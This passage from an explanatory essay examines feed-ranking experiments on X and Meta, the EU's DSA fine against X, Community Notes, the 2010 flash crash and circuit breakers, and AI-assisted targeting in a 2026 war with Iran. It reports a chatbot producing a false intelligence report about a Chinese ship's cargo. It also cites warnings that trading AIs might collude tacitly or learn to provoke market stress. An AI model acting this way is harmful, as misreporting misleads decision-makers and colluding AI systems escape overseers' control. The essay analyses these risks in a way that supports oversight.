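| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, but the algorithm boosted conservative posts more. News organisations' share fell by more than half.

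Gauthier and colleagues attribute the one-way effect to the accounts people followed. About 12% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who follow an activist keep seeing that activist's posts even if they later turn the algorithm off.

This explanation fits the data, but the two groups may differ in ways the researchers could not measure, since choosing the chronological feed takes some effort. Many of the people who chose it had probably used the algorithmic feed before, because that is the default, so the experiment is not a clean test of first exposure.

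The conservative tilt may not be Musk's doing either. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on about two million users, in which Twitter's own team found that the ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones.

### Why Meta's experiments found no change in attitudes

Andrew Guess and colleagues ran experiments with Meta during the 2020 US election and reported the results in Science in 2023. They switched some of the roughly 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users in the study to a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation.

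The result is compatible with the one from X. The researchers turned the algorithm off for Meta participants who were used to it, and this had no effect, just as turning it off had none on X. Nobody has tested turning the algorithm on for Facebook users who aren't used to it.

A chronological feed also affects several kinds of post at once. On Facebook it reduced uncivil posts but increased political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources, and these changes may have cancelled each other out. Piccardi and colleagues targeted only the hostile posts, and theirs was the only one of the three experiments that changed people's feelings about the other party.

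In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced misinformation in its normal feed. The comparison group, which used that feed, therefore saw less misinformation than usual, and this could have hidden some of the harm the feed ordinarily does.

None of these experiments can measure how the ranking changes what people post, because a person who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by people competing for attention in the algorithmic one. If the ranking leads political parties to attack their opponents, as Polish and Spanish parties told Facebook, people read the attacks whichever feed they use. Detecting that effect would require changing the ranking for a whole country or network.

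### What the published code leaves out

X has been more open about its ranking than Facebook was. In March 2023 it published much of the code, and soon afterwards the number of points the ranking gave to each of ten kinds of response. A like added 0.5 points, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then responded to 75. A report to the moderators subtracted 369. Publishing these figures let anyone question whether a reply should count as much as 27 likes.

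But nobody outside X could use the code to work out a particular user's feed, because X published neither the trained model that predicts the user's responses nor the data behind it. Outsiders also could not tell whether the settings on the company's servers still matched the published ones a month later. None of the ten responses in the formula concerns party politics, so reading it would not have revealed the conservative tilt. Gauthier and colleagues found the tilt by comparing the content of the two feeds.

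In January 2026 X moved to a ranking system based on the design of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, and also published its code. The new model reads a user's history of likes, replies and other actions and predicts what they will do next. X's engineers said they had removed all the hand-written features the old system relied on. The release listed the kinds of response that count but not how many points each is worth, so in this respect outsiders learned less from it than from the 2023 version.

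The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* raises the possibility that the political bias found in Grok's answers will also appear in the new ranking. The two models share a design, but one is trained to write text and the other to predict clicks, so bias in the first does not imply bias in the second. Still, the published code is not enough to rule it out. The three experiments on X all predate the change, so researchers would have to repeat them to find out what the new system promotes.

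### The powers in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders some rights to this kind of information. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling (the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour). Every year they must assess "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and children, take measures to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. They must also give qualified researchers access to public data. Researchers who want internal data have to apply to a national regulator. The European Commission supervises these platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

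A feed without profiling protects people who choose it early, but most people never leave the default. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that switching to it later does less for someone who has spent years following accounts the algorithm recommended.

The risk assessments depend on what the company decides to look at. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users got Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok as a risk, although the company had built it into the platform. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

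Researchers with data could check such claims, and access to data is where the Commission found X at fault.

### The fine against X

The Commission began investigating X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025, its first fine under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2025) summarises the three breaches the Commission found: the blue checkmark misled users, X's public archive of advertisements was not transparent or reliable enough, and its terms of service barred researchers from collecting public information independently, for example by scraping (copying public pages automatically).

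The checkmark used to mean that Twitter had confirmed who someone was, but X began selling it to subscribers. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports the Commission's calculation that X's staff spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each account. X also places subscribers' replies higher under other people's posts, and more expensive subscriptions give a larger boost. This boost is the only part of the three breaches that concerns how X ranks posts.

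On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for the advertising archive and researchers' access. X promised to process applications faster, provide data for free and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping. *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches* (Pala, 2026) reports that the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had called the plan "overall inadequate". After the Board gave its opinion, the Commission clarified several points that X must take into account (*EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*, The Brussels Times). X has six months to carry out the plan, and an external audit will follow. Researchers may therefore not get the access that the law already guaranteed until January 2027, more than three years after the investigation opened.

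In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X's recommendations to the new Grok-based ranking and opened a separate case on Grok. According to *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*, from the Cypriot news site Sigmalive, one question in the Grok case is whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before introducing functions that could seriously change the platform's risks. Vergnolle noted in early December that the Commission had still not decided that case.

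### The charge of censorship

During the investigation, X argued that the Commission should issue more guidelines before enforcing the DSA. The Commission answered that companies could comply with the law as it stood, according to Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*. After the fine, Musk closed the Commission's advertising account on X, though MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* notes that the Commission had stopped buying advertisements there two years earlier. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called the fine an attack on American technology platforms and the American people. Later that month, his department barred five people from entering the United States: Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the law, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

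The three breaches concern a misleading badge, an archive of advertisements and access to public data. X can remedy all of them without deleting any posts, so "censorship" is the wrong word for this fine. The criticism applies more strongly to the duty to reduce systemic risks, which include negative effects on "civic discourse". A company that cannot tell what that term covers may hide lawful posts to be safe, and the Commission, a political body, judges whether the company has done enough.

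The Commission also made the charge of censorship harder to answer by keeping its decision secret. The Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives published the text in January 2026. When EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels organisation that studies disinformation, asked for the document, the Commission refused, partly to protect the commercial interests of the companies it investigates. Europeans who wanted to check the charge therefore had to rely on the committee, a critic of the Commission, for the text.

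The Commission has gone further towards changing a ranking in its case against TikTok. In November 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's "For You" feed leads people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, for example about weight loss or sadness. It found that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of users' requests to see less of something, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*. The Commission suggests, among other remedies, that TikTok give those requests more weight and stop using viewing time to choose videos. TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*, and can respond before any final decision.

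If the Commission confirms this view, a regulator would be changing what a feed optimises, which the fine against X did not do. The case for such a change is strong when someone repeatedly asks to see fewer videos about dieting and still gets them. For political posts, the results from Milli and colleagues' third feed are a reason to test the change first.

### Community Notes and agreement across divides

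Community Notes, one part of X, already follows a different objective. Volunteers write short corrections or explanations for posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful these notes are. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. If 90 raters were on one side and 10 on the other, simple voting would favour the larger side.

| | Helpful, say the 90 | Helpful, say the 10 | Simple vote | Average of the two sides |
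|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 50% |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Note A wins the vote because the larger side likes it, but Note B has support from both sides. The software achieves something similar without asking anyone about their politics. In simplified form, it assumes that

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

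The software estimates all of these quantities from past ratings. If the raters who like Note A always like notes of that kind, the software attributes their approval to the note's slant. Only the helpfulness term counts towards publication, and it has to pass a fixed threshold.

Notes clearly reduce engagement with a post once they appear. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) examined about 40,000 posts and found that adding a note cut subsequent reposts by 46% and likes by 44%. But total reposts over a post's lifetime fell by only about 12%, because most came before the note. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that introducing the notes system had reduced overall engagement with misleading posts, and they also suspected that the notes came too late.

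The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analysed some 1.7 million notes in 2025 and reported that X had left more than 90% of them unpublished. Many of these were probably poor or unnecessary, but the rule also holds back accurate notes on subjects where the two sides rarely agree. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk's company has sued, looked at 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. Ordinary users saw no such note on 209 of them.

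A lower threshold would let more notes through, and faster, but more of them would be accepted by only one side. Outsiders can work out how large these effects would be by rerunning the calculation with a different threshold, because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code. They cannot do this with the main feed, which determines how many people see a misleading post before its note appears.

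## The flash crash of 6 May 2010: many programs and no one in charge of the whole

Facebook and X can each change how their own feed ranks posts for all users, but no single company controls a modern stock market. Thousands of firms run trading programs on about a dozen competing exchanges, and each firm controls only its own programs. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5–6% in four and a half minutes, on top of losses earlier that day. They regained most of that fall within about a quarter of an hour, and no news explained either movement.

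### From one large sale to shares at one cent

In the United States the SEC regulates share trading and the CFTC regulates futures. Their staffs reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010). Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt when, at 2:32 p.m. New York time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies, so anyone who sells one gains if the index falls. Waddell & Reed owned shares and wanted protection against a further drop.

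The company used a program whose only instruction about pace was to keep its sales at 9% of all E-mini trading in the previous minute. It set no minimum price or duration. The sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of this size by the same company had taken more than five hours, because staff entered some orders by hand and used programs that took account of price and time.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds, were among the first buyers. They did not want to keep the E-mini contracts they bought, so they sold them on, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Other buyers bought E-minis and sold the underlying shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy E-minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts,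 less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange where E-minis trade, told legislators that the price then fell 12.75 points in about half a second as several traders sold 1,100 contracts between them. As a safeguard, the exchange's software stopped all trades for five seconds if a chain of automatic sales was about to move the E-mini by more than six points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set a new opening price. After the pause the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

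Individual shares kept falling. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved suspiciously fast, which was prudent for each firm but removed buyers from the market. Some of the offers that remained were placeholders at absurd prices, which dealers had entered only because the rules required them to quote a price. Accenture's shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m., at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple's briefly traded at almost $100,000. Over 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many were for small investors, some of whom had left standing orders to sell if a share fell below a certain price, to limit their losses. The exchanges later cancelled the trades.

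### How sales raised volume and volume raised sales

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes a loop in which the first sales increased trading volume, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. The program's own sales could not have driven this loop alone. In a hypothetical example, other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program begins by selling 900. If the buyers do not resell them, total volume rises to 10,900, the program sells 981 in the next minute, and its rate soon settles at 989.

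The result changes if fast traders resell the contracts. If each contract changes hands r times within the minute, then

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (10,000 + r × this minute's sales).

| Contracts the program sells | Each changes hands once | 5 times | 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Minute 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| Minute 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| Minute 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 4,056 |
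| Eventually | 989 | 1,636 | no limit |

Sales grow without limit once 0.09 × r is greater than 1, which happens when r is 12 or more trades per contract. The value of r depends on what the seller and all the fast traders do together, so none of them chooses it. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute.

Waddell & Reed's program used trading volume as a proxy for the market's ability to absorb a sale. This usually works because a busy market tends to have many willing buyers. On 6 May, however, much of the volume came from firms passing the same unwanted contracts to one another. A rule to stop selling after a 1% fall in price, for example, would have interrupted the loop.

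### The dispute over the cause

Fast traders were the early suspects. In *The Flash Crash* (Journal of Finance, 2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade by account on 6 May and the three days before. They found that fast traders did not change their pattern of buying and selling as prices fell. The firms that bought and resold within the day together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

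The researchers blamed fast traders more openly in earlier versions of the paper. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse, and in the 2014 version Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders had "contributed to it". These conclusions are compatible with the later finding, because a program that trades during a collapse exactly as it does on a quiet day can still deepen the collapse.

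In *The Flash Crash*, an article in Management Science, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen suggest that a break in the links between markets helps explain the crash, though they call their evidence "suggestive". Normally, if a large seller pushes down the price of E-minis in Chicago, other traders buy them there and sell an equivalent fund in New York, so the seller indirectly reaches buyers in both places. Once the links had failed, a large seller could reach only local buyers. At the widest gap, E-minis cost over 1% less than buyers were offering for the New York fund. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) reports that prices for the same shares also began to differ unusually between exchanges seconds before the crash.

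According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, selling in these conditions cost Waddell & Reed an estimated $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or about 2–6% of the value of the sale. The company therefore had a strong reason to stop the program, but it sold most of its contracts after the links had broken.

In 2015 American prosecutors added another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders the trader intends to cancel. His program kept several very large sell orders a few steps above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. On 6 May it changed its orders more than 81,000 times but sold only 81 contracts. At their height the orders made up 20–29% of all offers to sell, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K.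 Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance of orders that day. He did not admit to causing the crash, and he made his admission while settling with the authorities. His program had cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m., shortly before the steepest fall. When a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in 2020, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

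Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, consider it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused it. They used complete records of E-mini orders and found that imbalances among orders far from the current price, like his, were almost unrelated to later price changes. The large sale in an unsettled market was enough to explain the crash, as the regulators' staffs had said. But they could not rule out that some firm's program had reacted to his orders, because analysts do not have the code of the programs that ran that day.

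They also question how much the five-second pause did to bring traders back. Reports of trades in the New York fund had been arriving later and later, so traders were looking at old prices without knowing it. Shortly after the pause, when the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late. Traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were current. Aldrich and colleagues describe this as a preliminary hypothesis, and the pause may have been necessary for the reports to catch up.

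### Limits that people set beforehand

The exchanges acted without settling the dispute. In June 2010 they began pausing trading in individual shares whose prices moved too fast, and in December they banned the placeholder prices. From 2013 they replaced the pauses with bands around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for most large companies and wider for smaller ones. With Accenture at $39.98, a 5% band would have prevented sales below about $37.98. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

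A separate rule halts trading across the whole stock market when prices fall far enough. Traders call all such halts circuit breakers. In 2010 the Dow Jones index had to fall at least 10% to trigger one, and a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. would not have stopped trading. Since 2013, trading has stopped for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%, except near closing time. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

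A circuit breaker lets people exercise judgement before an emergency. Nobody at CME Group could have recognised the collapse, consulted colleagues and stopped the market within half a second, but its staff had already decided, with time to think, that a sudden move of six points was suspicious and that five seconds was a reasonable wait. On the day, the software only had to detect the move, and the staff did not have to notice anything, unlike the manager who watches a bank's approvals on a screen.

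A rule set in advance cannot take account of why prices are falling, so the same halt applies whether a program has gone wrong or a war has begun. The limit must also be chosen in advance. A limit of 1% would interrupt ordinary trading many times a day, while a limit of 30% would have done nothing in 2010. An advisory committee to the two regulators thought that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. In Ashby's terms, a halt is one response to many different disturbances, so somebody has to use the pause to find a better response.

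The other main remedy was a shared record. The regulators' staffs took almost five months to explain a few minutes of trading, partly because they had to assemble data from many exchanges and firms. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail that tracks every order for shares and share options from its origin to its completion or cancellation. Firms began reporting to it in 2020. Investigators can use the trail to find out which firm placed an order and when, but not why the firm's program placed it. The trail also omits futures, which a different agency regulates, even though the 2010 crash began in E-mini futures.

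### When halts spread the disorder

The price bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, after fears about China's economy caused a worldwide sell-off. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that the E-mini had already fallen by 5%, the most its rules allowed, before New York opened. Traders therefore could not use it to judge how much further the market might fall.

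At the opening, safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange delayed trading in many shares. Nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds did not start trading on time, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Such a fund holds a basket of shares, and investors can trade the fund like a share. Dealers normally keep its price close to the value of the basket by buying whichever of the two is cheaper.

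Suppose a fund holds two shares that were each worth $50 the day before. One opens at $50, the other has not opened, and the fund trades at $90. A dealer who buys the fund at that price gains $10 if the second share also opens at $50, but loses $5 if it opens at $35. Since she cannot tell which will happen, she may offer only $80 or stay out. The fund's price then falls further, reaches the lower limit of its price band, and the fund stops trading too.

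There were 1,278 trading halts that morning, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said that some of these products had traded far below the value of their holdings, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the SEC, in its study, blamed opening procedures and trading rules for making matters worse.

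Delayed openings cannot explain everything. The price of a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq exchange also moved violently, although all Nasdaq shares had opened on schedule, and about 80% of exchange-traded products had no halt. But the exchanges had designed their safeguards largely for individual shares on individual exchanges, and each safeguard removed a price that traders elsewhere needed. From 2017 the exchanges coordinated their halts more closely, so that a share resumes trading elsewhere only after its main exchange has set a new price by auction.

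A halt can also make people sell earlier because they fear they will soon be unable to. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a market-wide rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. The two limits were so close together that a pause at 5% gave investors a strong reason to sell before the market closed. The market hit both limits on the first day. Three days later it shut within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening.

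### Four halts in March 2020

As Covid-19 spread, the 7% limit stopped the whole American stock market on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. A group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and found no sign that investors had rushed to sell as the limit approached. The group was assessing its members' own rules, but the market did stop and reopen in an orderly way each time.

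Prices did not bounce back as they had in 2010. On 16 March the index ended the day 12% down, well below the level at which the halt had begun. Investors had good reasons to think that companies were worth less, so the fall was not a failure of the rule. Share prices reached their low on 23 March, the day the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, announced that it would buy government bonds without a fixed limit and support lending to companies. A 15-minute halt could not replace the work of judging the cause of the crisis and choosing a response, for which officials had weeks.

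### AI traders that behave alike

The trading program of 2010 followed a rule that one person could read. Newer systems can learn their strategies from data, and many firms may build them on the same few AI models. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, warned that such firms could take similar positions and act in the same way under stress. It also said that a system might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make such stress more likely.

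Regulators know little about how close this is. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from major economies, warned in 2024 that widespread use of the same models and data could make trading more correlated. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring the use of AI and lacked good data on it. In 2025 Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji used simulations to show that trading programs that learn by trial and error can learn to compete less with one another without communicating or being told to. Real markets contain many more kinds of trader than their model does.

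Firms can overwhelm a market together even when each stays within its own limits. Ten funds might each have permission to sell up to 5,000 E-minis in a few minutes. In 2010 intermediaries were willing to hold 6,000 contracts, enough to absorb one fund's sale. But if all ten funds used similar models and reacted to the same headline, they would try to sell 50,000. Each fund's risk manager would see only that fund's order, which would look acceptable.

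The existing halts would stop the fastest part of such a fall, and the price bands would prevent trades at one cent. Both are less suited to what happens when trading resumes. In 2010 buyers with different opinions were available at that point, but ten similar programs may all sell again after a five-minute pause. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund advised authorities to consider new or revised circuit breakers for crashes that AI trading might cause. Some large markets have no common halt. The pound lost about 9% against the dollar within minutes on 7 October 2016 in the currency market, where banks and other firms trade largely outside exchanges.

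In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what happened, and recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run stress tests for a market shock driven by AI. Such a test could present several firms' systems with the same bad news and add up the orders they produce. A regulator would then know the total, which no single firm can see, but only for the shocks that the test's designers had thought to include.

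## AI-assisted intelligence and targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The program that sold futures in May 2010 needed no approval for individual trades. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, software helped American commanders identify targets, but the commanders made the final decision on each strike. People therefore had a chance to stop two serious mistakes. They caught a planned boarding of a Chinese ship shortly before it began, but missed the other mistake, and American missiles destroyed a school. The Pentagon did not comment on the ship and had not released its report on the school by mid-October, so much of the evidence comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

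### A false report about a ship's cargo

In spring 2026, an intelligence report produced with the help of a chatbot circulated across the US military. It falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September 2026, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

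The underlying intelligence concerned the ship's cargo manifest and came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*. The military moved to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

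| Step | Who was present | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot | The analyst | Which chatbot it was, and what the ship was really carrying |
| Writing the report with AI | The analyst | Whether the analyst checked the answer or suspected an error |
| Circulating the report | Its recipients across the military | Which checks it went through, if any |
| Preparing to board | Commanders, armed personnel, aircrews | How many minutes or hours remained |
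| Re-examining the intelligence | Unnamed officials | What made them look |

Some details are better supported than others. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports four sources for the move to intercept the ship, two for the preparations to board it and two for the aircraft already in the air. The phrase "almost started a war" is often repeated, but it is one person's judgement. Accounts of CNN's story also differ on who combined the secret intercepts with public information. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave both to the chatbot, while in other versions the chatbot combined them. If the chatbot did, the analyst may never have read some of the material behind its answer.

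A person was present at every step, but the second use of AI was probably what most hid the weakness of the claim. Anyone who saw the chat would have known the claim came from a chatbot, whereas a standard report looks the same whether its author spent a week or a minute on the sources. Under American intelligence standards, analysts are supposed to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainty, so recipients could reasonably assume that somebody had done so. This is an inference, since the report's text is not public and may have contained caveats that its readers ignored.

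Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, found the story all too believable. She said in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their data, and that AI makes it much easier to feel confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

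An episode from 1993 supports her point about the time before AI. The United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until the governments agreed on an inspection in Saudi Arabia, which found none. China was furious, but no fighting followed. A boarding in 2026 might not have led to war either, but with armed Americans boarding a Chinese ship during another war, diplomats would have had much less time than in 1993.

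The boarding was called off because somebody checked the original source. If a rule required that check before any boarding, the safeguard worked, though very late, but if it happened only because one officer was suspicious, the next false report may get through. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools and have no common standard for verifying their output. Several sources added that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*.

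### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, though officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some personnel knew within hours.

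The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The military's record of the site was out of date, which is the best-established fact about the strike because anyone can compare the satellite images. In 2013 the buildings belonged to one compound. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

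The evidence about what happened inside the military comes from unnamed officials, who told Bloomberg that an American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a military facility in 2026.

CNN reported in July that the targeting systems had also carried warnings that some Iranian records were old and needed review. Three sources said that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the reason was "expediency" and that it had contributed directly to the strike on the school. Aydogan (2026) adds in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that analysts had updated records of mobile and more threatening sites first. That order makes sense for missile launchers, which move, but records of fixed sites can also become outdated,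 as when a building is turned into a school.

If CNN's sources are right, software displayed a warning and people overrode it, which is the opposite of automation bias. The commanders had the authority and at least some of the information they needed, but they put speed first.

The Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm might have objected. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to map where civilians were and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut most of them, and the team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, went from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites current and former officials who said the programme would almost certainly have reduced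 civilian harm over the previous year. Whether it would have done so at Minab is uncertain. A specialist could well have noticed the playground in a recent image, but only if she had reached this target among a thousand others.

### What Maven did, and what nobody has shown

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video with AI. Google worked on the project but pulled out in 2018 after employees protested. The data company Palantir replaced it and now makes the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data, such as satellite images and intelligence reports, for the people who plan and order strikes. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article that cites Reuters, links Maven to almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

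Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other possible targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken hours in earlier conflicts. People involved in the Pentagon's review said that, before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

None of this establishes that AI picked out the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not show an AI system deciding on the attack by itself. Planners already wanted to hit the Revolutionary Guard's navy, and the records listed this site as a Guard facility, so they could have made the same mistake without AI. It is therefore also unclear how much Maven's ranking mattered.

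The officials' criticism is narrower. They say some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true. Staff may have counted on a check that Palantir had never promised, so that each side thought the other was responsible for it. Similarly, the modellers and loan officers in the invented bank each left the weak cases to the other group.

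How this fits with CNN's account is also unclear. The databases may have held warnings that Maven did not display, which would be a design fault, or Maven may have displayed them and commanders dismissed them. The Pentagon's report could settle this.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has added more public information and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so errors remain there until an analyst fixes them.

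A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions have already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but nobody can tell how good the functions are without knowing how many anomalies they missed. The military could measure this by planting known schools and clinics in a practice list. It would also need to watch how staff behave, because people who already expected Maven to catch old records will expect it even more now.

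### A target every 86 seconds

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one person who took the targets in sequence would have had about 86 seconds for each. Militaries do not work like that. Many teams work in parallel, and they start before the first missile flies. More generally,

minutes per target = teams × minutes available ÷ targets.

Twenty teams reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours have 28.8 minutes for each target. With 48 hours, they have almost an hour. Suppose it takes 45 minutes to compare old and new images of a site, search public sources and look for analysts' notes in other systems. The teams would then need 37.5 hours, so they would finish comfortably in two days but fall far short in one.

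Extra teams or faster software can create time for checking, but a commander can use up that time by asking for more targets. If the list grows to 2,000, the teams with 48 hours again have 28.8 minutes per target. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for finalising targets. Maven sped up compiling the list, but somebody still had to check what was at each address.

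One remaining specialist on Central Command's civilian-harm team, working 24 hours without a break, would have had 86 seconds to review each of 1,000 targets. The original ten, sharing the work, would have had a little over 14 minutes for each.

### Twenty seconds for each name in Gaza

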